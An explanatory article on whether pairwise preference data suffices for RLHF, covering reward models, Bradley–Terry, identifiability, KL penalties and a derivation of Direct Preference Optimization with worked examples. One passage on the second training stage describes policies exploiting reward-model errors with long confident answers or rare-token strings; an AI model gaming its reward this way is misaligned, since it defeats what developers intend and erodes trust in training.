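# Is preference data enough for RLHF? Direct preference optimisation, reward models and the policy behind the data

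## Comparisons, policies and the standard RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. It suits goals that are easier to recognise than to write down. A person can rarely give a paragraph a meaningful numerical score, as Rawat notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026), but can usually say which of two is better.

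The method was first developed in robotics and games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and used their judgements to train the agents. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Researchers applied the method to language models from 2019, and ChatGPT made it famous. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised 2026) describes it as one part of post-training, a longer process that also includes imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

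Suppose a learning algorithm receives two recordings of a robot arm trying to put a block into a bin. In one, the block lands in the bin, and in the other it ends up on the floor. A rater has marked the successful attempt as better, but nobody recorded which control program was driving the arm in either one. The movements in the successful attempt may be worth copying, or they may have been poor movements that succeeded by luck. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences over behaviour from many different sources are not enough to teach a system to make a series of decisions, and that the learner also needs to know which source produced the behaviour.

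Comparisons like this one are common in robotics, though usually for testing. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators run pairs of control programs on real robots and judge them, choosing the scene and task themselves. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) uses pairs of simulated videos that start from identical conditions, and its raters also explain each choice in writing, which made their labels more accurate. Raters in both projects don't know which program is which, but the organisers have to keep track because they want to rank the programs. A dataset for training may not include this record.

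### States, actions and values

A version of the block task with invented numbers illustrates the vocabulary. A *state* is the situation the robot is in. The robot acts in two states, when the block is on the table and when it is in the gripper. An *action* is what the robot does in a state. With the block on the table, the only action is to grip it, which works three times in four; otherwise the block falls to the floor and the attempt ends. With the block in the gripper, the robot can carry it to the bin, which works nine times in ten, or toss it, which works half the time.

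A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The careful program carries the block with probability 0.75 and tosses it with probability 0.25, and the hasty program's probabilities are reversed. The *behaviour policy* of a recording is the policy that produced it. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in an attempt. A *segment* is a stretch of a trajectory that a rater sees, often ending before the attempt does.

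A *reward* is a number that measures how desirable a single step is. In the block task, it is 1 when the block lands in the bin and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. In many problems, a discount factor γ shrinks later rewards for every step of delay, but the block task is short enough to leave γ at 1, so the return is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Two further quantities describe what to expect on average. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state s when policy π makes all the decisions. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the robot takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. The two are linked by

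$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s')\big],$$

where s′ is the state that comes next. For the careful program, the value of having the block in the gripper is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. Gripping works three times in four, so the value one step earlier is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The table adds the hasty program and the best policy available, which always carries.

| | Careful | Hasty | Always carry |
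|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of carrying | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| V, block in gripper | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| V, block on table (also Q of gripping) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.675 |

In the bottom row, gripping the block is the same action in the same state in all three columns, but its value ranges from 0.45 to 0.675 depending on what the policy does afterwards.

A recording gives some evidence about the policy behind it, but is far from a full record of that policy. Lambert writes the probability of a trajectory as a product of factors. Some are the policy's probabilities of picking each recorded action. The others depend on the world, and are the probabilities of the starting state and of each later state given the state and action before it. Suppose a recording shows the robot gripping the block, tossing it, and getting it into the bin. The hasty program produces this in 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.5, or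 about 28%, of its attempts, and the careful program in about 9%. The hasty program is therefore about three times as likely as the careful one to produce this recording.

The outcome is also a poor guide to which program is better. Out of 100 pairs with one attempt from each program, only the careful program will get its block in the bin in about 33, and only the hasty program will in about 18. The remaining 49 are ties. So the worse program wins more than a third of the 51 pairs that have a winner, even if the rater never makes a mistake.

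### One answer or many decisions

Most work on language models avoids this difficulty by ending each episode after one answer. The model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, note that many RLHF methods use this simplified setting, which statisticians call a contextual bandit. Because the model takes no further actions after the answer, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ equals the reward $r(s,a)$ and doesn't depend on the policy.

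In a sequential problem, each action helps determine the next state, so the question arises again. Lambert notes that a multi-turn conversation can also be modelled this way.

Whether transitions are deterministic or random is a separate matter. When a language model adds a word to a text, the next state is always the old text plus that word, even though the choice of word may be random. Balancing a pole on a moving cart, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, is sequential and usually deterministic, because equations of motion fix the next position exactly. One recording of an action there shows what that action always does from that position, whereas in the block task it shows only what happened once. A bad policy can reach a good state by luck, and an excellent one can end in a bad state. Cho and colleagues argue that methods built around language models run into trouble on tasks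 like this.

However, Q depends on the policy even in a deterministic world. If gripping and carrying always worked and tossing always failed, gripping would still be worth 0.75 under the careful program and 0.25 under the hasty one.

### From comparisons to a reward, and from a reward to a policy

The standard pipeline has two stages. For language models, developers prepare for these by training a model to imitate good answers. The result serves as the *reference policy*, the model before preference training. Raters then see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for the imitation step, 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

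The job of the first stage is to turn those choices into scores. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in a small one that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. This is the *explicit reward model*. It learns from the choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

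$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If A scores 2 points more than B, the probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.98 when A leads by 4 points.

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive the logistic formula from a model of how raters choose, which economists call random utility. The rater perceives each option's true score plus a random error, and picks the option with the larger total. If the errors are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the logistic formula follows exactly.

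Training then consists in choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. If the reward model puts the preferred answer 2 points ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If it puts the preferred answer 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13, and the training step pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. For video clips, Christiano and colleagues used the same formula with the summed reward of each clip as its score.

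If a success in the block task scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer the successful attempt only 73% of the time. This randomness is in the rater's choice. The formula has no term for a lucky toss or for the program that made the attempt.

In the second stage the reward model takes the place of the rater. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this process goes wrong. The reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that moves far enough from the answers the raters saw will find places where the score is high and the answer is bad. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and strings of rare tokens that happen to raise the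 score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The number α sets the strength of the penalty; many papers write it as β. The other new symbol is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

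$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

For example, suppose P is the careful program's probabilities once the block is in the gripper (carry 0.75, toss 0.25) and Q is the hasty program's (carry 0.25, toss 0.75). The carrying term is 0.75 × log 3 = 0.82 and the tossing term is 0.25 × log(1/3) = −0.27, so the divergence, which is their sum, is 0.55. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero.

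KL divergence can change when the two policies are swapped, so it is not a true distance. The divergence of the always-carry policy from the hasty one is log 4, about 1.39. In the other direction it is infinite, because the hasty policy tosses and the always-carry policy never does. The objective above puts the trained policy first, so the penalty is largest for behaviour that the reference policy would almost never produce.

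The same example shows the effect of α. We take the hasty program as the reference and consider only the decision made with the block in the gripper. Switching to the careful program raises the expected return from 0.6 to 0.8 and adds a penalty of 0.55α, so the switch improves the objective when α is below about 0.36. Always carrying, the best of the three policies, raises the return by another 0.1 but increases the divergence to 1.39, so it beats the careful program only when α is below about 0.12. A small α is attractive here only because the rewards are exact. With a learned reward model, a small α also leaves the policy free to exploit the reward model's errors.

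The second stage does not use the behaviour policy that produced the original recordings. If the reward model has correctly learned that blocks belong in bins, and the robot can practise, the robot will learn that carrying works better than tossing, whoever made the recordings. The lack of a record of that policy matters more when the robot cannot practise, or when a method such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns a policy directly from the comparisons without fitting a reward model.

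### Three meanings of "sufficient"

Whether preference data is enough depends on what it has to be enough for.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, even unlimited comparisons cannot single out one reward function as the right one because, as Liu and colleagues stress, only differences between rewards affect the probabilities. Scores of 0.9 for carrying and 0.5 for tossing therefore predict the same choices as scores of 5.9 and 5.5. Zeng and colleagues show that a unique best-fitting reward exists once the reward of one reference action is known, but the comparisons do not supply that number.

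Finding a good policy can require less information than identifying the reward. If a robot has to choose between carrying and tossing, the choice depends on carrying being 0.4 better, not on the absolute level of either reward. Rawat takes a similar view of RLHF, that it can produce useful policies even though the data only partly identify the reward.

Learning a good policy also requires data that include what such a policy would do. If every recording shows a toss, no number of comparisons will establish that carrying is better. Rawat gives an example in which an operator can keep or replace an engine, and the log contains the actual rewards, so nobody has to infer them. The log has forty examples of every combination of mileage and action except replacement at high mileage, which the best policy requires. The true value of this missing action is 4.31, but one standard method for learning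 from fixed data estimates it at 0, and a more cautious one at −2.78.

Even when unlimited preference data would be enough, a real dataset may be too small or too noisy. For the statistical models that Liu and colleagues review, the error in the estimated scores shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many. Some comparisons also carry much more information than others. When the chance of preferring A is p, the information about the score gap is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 for an even match, 0.10 for a gap of 2 and 0.02 for a gap of 4, so comparisons with an obvious winner add very little to what the reward model learns.

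Long sequences can make the requirement much harder to meet. Rawat cites a proof that in some tasks, any method limited to a fixed dataset needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of steps, unless the data cover every reachable state. A learner that can choose its own actions needs only a manageable number in those tasks. The proof concerns data with recorded rewards. Comparisons contain less information than recorded rewards, so they offer no obvious way around this limit.

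The block task shows the milder, ordinary form of the problem. One way to find the better program is to count each program's wins over the pairs that have a winner. The worse program is ahead about 24% of the time after five such pairs, but well under 1% of the time after about a hundred. Counting wins this way requires knowing which program made each attempt.

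## What pairwise comparisons reveal about a reward

More labels solve some of the problems with preference data, but even unlimited comparisons are consistent with several reward functions. If these functions reward different behaviour, no algorithm can determine from the comparisons which behaviour to teach.

Statisticians call this a question of *identifiability*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats data as sufficient for a purpose if every reward function that would have produced the same data as the true one serves that purpose equally well. For finding a good policy, all these reward functions must have the same optimal policies. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) applies this standard to models of human choice, calling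 a model identifiable if a learner with unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments, all generated by that model, is bound to arrive at a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

### Constants, shaping terms and episode length

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a single score, so it cannot represent a rater who usually prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, as Koriyama and Liang (2026) point out in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*. Only the differences between scores affect the choices, so the learner can add the same number to the scores of all the answers to a prompt without changing the predicted choices, and that number can differ between prompts. This does no harm, because a language model chooses its answers but not its prompts.

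Sequential tasks allow a larger family of harmless changes. Attach a number b(s) to every state, with zero for the states that end an attempt, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,b(s') - b(s).$$

The number b(s) is a *shaping term*. Over a complete attempt, each state's term is added once and subtracted once, except the starting state's, which no policy can influence. In the block task, let b be 0.5 when the block is in the gripper and 0 otherwise. This adds 0.5 to the reward for a successful grip and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for the next step, whether the robot carries or tosses the block, so every complete attempt has the same return as before.

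Skalse and colleagues prove that with Bradley–Terry raters, unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward except for shaping of this kind and the rewards of steps that can never happen, neither of which affects the best policy. Comparisons of shorter segments determine more of the reward. A segment that stops just after a successful grip has a partial return (the sum of the rewards within the segment) of 0.5 under the shaped reward and 0 under the original, so comparing it with a failed grip would distinguish the two rewards. If raters can compare possible segments of any length, including a single step against an empty segment, their choices determine the reward of every possible step exactly.

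Knox and colleagues study a more common arrangement, in which the two segments have equal length. Adding a constant c to the reward of every step then adds c times the segment length to both partial returns, so the difference between them stays the same. This is harmless if every episode lasts equally long, since all policies gain the same amount. It may not be harmless if episodes can end early, because policies can then gain different amounts.

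In one example, a robot must reach a goal on a grid and receives −1 for every step. A three-step route has a return of −3 and a five-step route −5, so the robot should take the shortest route. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes these returns to 3 and 5, and the best plan is then never to reach the goal. Yet a rater comparing two-step segments chooses at random in both cases, because both segments have a return of −2 under the first reward and 2 under the second. Even unlimited comparisons of this kind cannot show whether the robot should reach the goal or avoid it.

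Knox and colleagues saw this problem in experiments. Learning from partial returns did catastrophically badly in grid worlds with variable episode lengths unless they added a workaround. They suspect that this is one reason why researchers so often force every episode to the same length. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to add synthetic segment pairs to the training data to reduce the ambiguity about the constant. With these pairs, the learned behaviour beat random behaviour significantly more often.

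Single-step comparisons also contain no information about the discount factor γ. Suppose a robot can have a reward of 1 now or 3 two steps later. The delayed reward is worth 0.75 if γ is 0.5 and 2.43 if γ is 0.9, so the robot should take the immediate reward in the first case and wait in the second. Comparisons between individual steps come out the same in both cases, so someone has to supply γ separately. Neither γ nor the constant matters for a language model that gives one answer and stops.

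### A gamble that outcomes cannot settle

The ambiguities so far concern amounts that cancel. Labels without noise also lose the size of the differences in reward, which is a more basic loss. Knox and colleagues show this with a choice between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0. The risky one gives r_win half the time and −10 the other half, and then the episode ends. The risky action's average reward is (r_win − 10)/2, so it is the better choice only if r_win is above 10.

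Raters see recordings of what happened, and only three are possible: a safe choice, a gamble that won and a gamble that lost. A rater who always picks the higher reward ranks the win first, the safe choice second and the loss last. This ranking is the same for every positive value of r_win.

| | r_win = 11 | r_win = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the risky action | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Best action | Risky | Safe |
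| Ranking by outcome | Win, safe, loss | Win, safe, loss |
| Ranking by quality of decision | Win and loss tied, then safe | Safe, then win and loss tied |

If the true value is 11, a learner that settles on 9 fits an infinite dataset perfectly and plays safe when it should gamble.

Knox and colleagues show that deterministic tasks can produce this failure too. In an example with made-up numbers, a robot can take a short route, which has one step with a penalty of 2, or a long route, which has two steps. If each step of the long route has a penalty of 0.5, the total is 1 and the long route is better. If each has a penalty of 1.5, the total is 3 and the short route is better. A rater who compares single steps prefers either long-route step to the short-route step in both cases, so the comparisons don't reveal which route is better. Comparing two-step segments would solve this example, but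 some task has the same problem for any fixed segment length.

Comparing everything that follows an action, to the end of the episode, removes the deterministic trap. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, trains policies this way, without a reward model, by crediting each action according to how often its consequences beat those of other attempts. Yu proves that in deterministic environments the best policy is stable under this training and policies with room for improvement are not. When outcomes are random, the method can favour the worse action. Yu gives the example of a choice between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives a reward of 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The gamble loses 1.1 on average, but training moves towards it because it wins 90% of the comparisons.

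### Where the missing magnitudes can come from

The rater's mistakes are one source of information about the size of r_win. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who compares a win with a safe choice will occasionally pick the safe choice, and will do so more often when r_win is smaller. In 100,000 such comparisons, this happens about twice if r_win is 11 and about 12 times if it is 9, so it takes many comparisons to tell the two values apart. A less reliable rater would reveal the difference sooner. If we divide all the rewards by ten, which has the same effect as making the rater more error-prone, the rater prefers the win 75% of the time if r_win was originally 11 and 71% if it was 9. About a thousand comparisons are then enough to tell which value is correct.

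So noisy labels can reveal more about a reward than perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise, and on repeating each comparison enough times to measure how often each side wins. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) makes the first condition precise. In its procedure, raters compare a new trajectory with a fixed one many times, and the learner converts the winning frequency into a score difference. If the learner knows the formula that links the two, and that formula never goes flat, the procedure leads to a nearly optimal policy. If the formula is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to determine, even with only two candidate formulas.

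The formula assumed for rater errors can change which decision is best. Suppose a rater prefers the safe outcome to a loss 75% of the time, and a win to the safe outcome 90% of the time. If the errors are logistic, as in Bradley–Terry, the win's reward is exactly twice as far above the safe outcome's as the loss's is below it. If the errors are normally distributed, the ratio is 1.9. A gamble with a 34% chance of a win and a 66% chance of a loss is therefore better than the safe outcome under the logistic model, but worse under the normal one.

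Some noise contains no information about magnitudes. A rater who presses the wrong button a quarter of the time does so equally often whether the reward gap is 1 or 20. Yu found that his training method collapsed when such errors occurred at a rate of 25%, but was barely affected when the same rate of errors was concentrated on near-ties.

The learner also has to score outcomes rather than actions. In Yu's gamble, a Bradley–Terry rater prefers a payoff of 1 to a payoff of 0 about 73% of the time, and almost never prefers −20 to 0. The gamble therefore wins about 66% of comparisons. A reward model given only the agent's action, and not the outcome, will learn from these labels that gambling is better.

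Instead of relying on mistakes, developers could ask raters about the gamble itself. If a rater chooses between "a sure 0" and "an even chance of r_win or −10" before knowing the result, the choice shows whether r_win is above or below 10. Varying the odds until the rater is indifferent shows its exact value. The chance of winning at that point is about 48% if r_win is 11, and about 53% if it is 9. Economists call such options lotteries, and have measured preferences with them since von Neumann and Morgenstern's work in the 1940s. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of lotteries over complete trajectories determine the reward up to shaping, its overall scale and the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach. None of these three changes which policy is best in the same environment.

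Knox and colleagues propose something similar, but without asking raters about odds. Their raters judge decisions by the *optimal advantage*,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

where the stars mean that the agent behaves optimally from then on. It is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. In the block task, carrying has an optimal advantage of 0, and tossing has 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 even when the block lands in the bin. Knox and colleagues call the negative of this quantity regret, and add it up over a segment. The last row of the table above ranks the three recordings by it. A winning gamble and a losing one tie, because they contain the same decision, and the ranking reverses when r_win crosses 10.

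Preferences based on regret provably identify the optimal policies, with or without noise. Segments made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret, the lowest possible, so they tie for first in the ranking. If the dataset contains every possible segment, these top-ranked segments include every optimal action in every state, which is enough to write down the optimal policies.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. Every pair of segments has to appear infinitely often, which no real dataset comes near, and the learner has to know that raters judge by regret. The raters must be able to recognise optimal behaviour, which is the knowledge the robot is supposed to acquire. Knox and colleagues also tested whether people do judge by regret.

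### Trade-offs between prompts

A language model may answer one prompt at a time, and for each prompt it is enough to know which answer is best. But training changes the answers to many prompts at once, and a change that improves some may make others worse. Choosing between two models is then a gamble over which prompt will arrive, so it also matters how much better or worse each answer is.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, turn this into an impossibility theorem. It has four premises:

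1. The developer has consistent preferences between whole models, and these settle which answer is better on each prompt.
2. Each label records only which of two answers to the same prompt is better. There can be any number of labels.
3. Training can reach some models and not others, because of the network's limits and the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.
4. A successful algorithm has to find the developer's favourite among the reachable models, whatever the developer's preferences and whichever models are reachable.

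Suppose training can reach just two models, which differ on two prompts. Model 1 is better on the first prompt and model 2 on the second. Two developers agree on which model is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. They want different models, but their labels are identical, so any algorithm will return the same model to both, and one of them will get the model they didn't want.

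In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while the other has slightly better style on two prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons.

The theorem depends most on its third premise. If training could reach every combination of answers, an algorithm could choose the better answer to each prompt, and magnitudes would be irrelevant. Whitfill and Slocum have some evidence that real training can't do this. They followed 100 held-out examples through a DPO run, and although the average loss fell, 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. The fourth premise is also demanding, because it requires an algorithm to succeed for every developer. The theorem proves that every algorithm fails for some developer, but not how often this happens or how serious the failures are.

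*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) quantifies the loss from relying on preference data. It treats a pretrained language model as a fixed set of *circuits*, each a way of answering, and post-training as learning which circuit to use for which query. It assumes that the rater makes no mistakes and compares every pair of circuits on every query, that the algorithm can request labels during training, and that computing power is unlimited. The only restriction is that there are far more queries than circuits or internal representations, so the model has to treat many different queries alike.

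Under these conditions, for any pretrained model and any algorithm, there is some objective on which the best reachable model beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of circuits, so 100 times as many circuits makes the guaranteed worst-case factor 10 times as large. The proof divides the queries into groups that the model can barely tell apart, and assigns each group a different best circuit. The model cannot do well on every group, so it must neglect at least one group's best circuit. The proof then gives that circuit almost all the value for its group, and gives all circuits almost equal value for the other groups, while keeping every label correct.

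This worst case was built to defeat the algorithm, but Zhao and colleagues argue that something like it happens when models learn to reason. On three problems that the model cannot tell apart in advance, a direct style of answering might score 1, 1 and 0, while a careful style that backtracks to check its work scores 0.9 every time. The direct style wins two comparisons out of three, but the careful one has the higher total, 2.7 against 2. To test whether labels penalise such caution, Zhao and colleagues took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them. It chose the direct answer in a large majority of cases. People might choose differently, but the result makes sense for any rater who looks at one pair at a time, since backtracking only adds length to an answer that would have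 been right anyway.

### How much noise and richer labels can repair

Both theorems assume noiseless labels, but real labels are noisy. If raters follow the logistic formula, they will be nearly unanimous about the medical error and closer to evenly split about style, and a learner can use these frequencies to weigh one against the other. This works only if raters are equally noisy on every kind of prompt, because otherwise the same frequency corresponds to different reward differences on different prompts.

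Whitfill and Slocum doubt that choice frequencies reveal preference strength in practice. Raters will almost always prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both frequencies are close to 100%, although the stakes are very different. Most datasets also contain only one label for each pair, so there is no frequency to measure. Whitfill and Slocum also measured preference strength directly, and they argue against Bradley–Terry because these measurements do not follow a logistic distribution. This last argument is weak, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that a rater's errors about a given pair are logistic but allows the true gaps to have any distribution across the dataset.

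Zhao and colleagues add that the name "Bradley–Terry" covers more than one assumption. In the version used for RLHF, the chance of choosing an answer depends on the difference between two utilities. In another version, that chance is the answer's share of the total utility. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 then give the same probabilities as 0.09 and 0.01, so the labels contain no information about how much a query matters. They prove an even worse bound for this version, proportional to the number of circuits itself.

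Ordinary reward models do pick up some information about how strong preferences are. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained Bradley–Terry models on simulated choices with known utilities, and the sizes of the learned reward gaps correlated with the sizes of the true utility gaps. One label per pair can be enough for this because a neural network gives similar scores to similar answers, and so in effect pools their labels. The gaps are unreliable, though, and if raters only compare poems with poems and code with code, the data don't determine how a poem should score against a program. Kaufmann and colleagues add a second signal, the time a rater takes to decide, on the theory that quick choices reflect strong preferences. They rank each rater's comparisons by speed, which avoids comparing fast workers with slow ones. In the simulations, this method matched the ordinary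 model's performance with 61–83% of the data. *GOPO* (2026) instead updates the policy from the ranks of the rewards, so that it doesn't depend on their sizes.

The direct remedy is to ask people how much better one answer is. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. Whitfill and Slocum then trained models to match these amounts, using a variant of DPO. In theory, this method recovers the developer's favourite model if there is enough data and each extra unit of money is worth the same whatever the amount.

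They tested it in three ways. In the first test, labellers judged answers to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. The payment data led to the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The second test used another reward model as the source of truth, and the new method achieved a 50% higher average reward, but the labels were exact. The third test used the real payment data in ordinary training, and the gains were smaller. The two methods chose the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When choices were weighted by willingness to pay, the new method scored 56.7% and ordinary DPO 52.8%. On questions of style, the new method scored only 55.6% against 66.7%, a trade-off that the argument about medical errors supports. However, no money changed hands, and people's stated willingness to pay can differ from what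 they would really pay.

Developers might not need many such measurements. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory in which adding numerical ratings to the comparisons keeps the worst-case loss within a constant factor. In that result, the number of ratings is proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of circuits.

Graded labels are a cheaper compromise, and some datasets already have them. Instead of only choosing an answer, raters mark it as slightly better, better or significantly better. Developers have usually handled these grades with rules of thumb, such as demanding a larger score gap for stronger preferences, with the size of the gap set by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the boundaries between grades together with the scores. If the score gap between two answers is d and the upper boundary of grade k is ζ_k,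 then

$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - d).$$

For example, if "better" covers score gaps from 1.5 to 3, two answers with a gap of 2 are graded "better" 35% of the time and "significantly better" 27% of the time. Even with grades, the data may not determine the scale of the scores. If a solution puts every training example in the right grade, multiplying all the scores and boundaries by any number above 1 fits the data better, so Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on large boundaries.

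Their best version had the highest average in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark. On held-out data it predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. Adding boundaries to a finished reward model achieved 16% and 49% at best. When their version ranked two answers wrongly, the average gap between their scores was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Some of that reduction may come from the penalty, which keeps scores small in general. The grades also have a maximum, so an answer could be labelled "significantly better" whether the other answer contained a spelling mistake or a dangerous dose, and the label would again fail to separate the two cases.

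Fitting a different kind of model to the same labels does not remove these limits. In Whitfill and Slocum's proof, the two developers' datasets are identical, so the result holds whether the algorithm first fits an explicit reward model or, like DPO, trains the policy directly. Both methods normally use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn choices into magnitudes, so both inherit its errors. Richer labels can help either method. Afsharrad and colleagues tested their grades on reward models but also outline a version for DPO.

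## How Direct Preference Optimization removes the explicit reward model

The standard pipeline fits a reward model to people's choices and then runs reinforcement learning against it. For the usual KL-regularised objective, a formula gives, in theory, the exact best policy for any reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) inverts this formula to show that every policy is the best one for some reward. Developers can therefore fit a language model to people's choices as though it were a reward model, and if the fit is good, the language model is already the policy they wanted.

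### From the objective to the loss

For a single prompt x, the objective of the second stage is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y) - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

This is the reward minus α times the KL divergence, because the divergence is the average of the log ratio. To find the policy that maximises J, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}.$$

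This policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The *normalising constant* Z(x) makes the results add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \alpha\log Z(x).$$

Putting this expression for r into J, the reference policy drops out and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \alpha\log Z(x) - \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

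The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and α is 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability × e^reward | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.48 |
| Best probability | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Log ratio of best to reference | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 |

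The third row adds up to Z = 2.79, and dividing each entry by Z gives the best policy's probabilities. Each log ratio in the last row is the reward minus 1.03, the logarithm of Z. The best policy scores 1.03 on the objective, compared with 0.70 for the reference policy and 0.39 for a policy that always answers C.

For a real language model, nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers that are 100 tokens long. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels:

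$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = \alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

The last step is to put this difference into the loss for training a reward model, with the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

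The average is over the recorded comparisons. The quantity α log(π/π_ref), called the *implicit reward*, replaces the reward model's score.

In the example, Bradley–Terry raters prefer B to A 73% of the time, C to B 73% and C to A 88%. The loss is lowest when the implicit rewards for these pairs differ by 1, 1 and 2. B must then be 0.3/0.5 × e = 1.63 times as likely as A, and C 2.96 times as likely as A. Since the probabilities add up to 1, A's is 0.18. All three probabilities match the table, so DPO has found the best policy from the choices alone.

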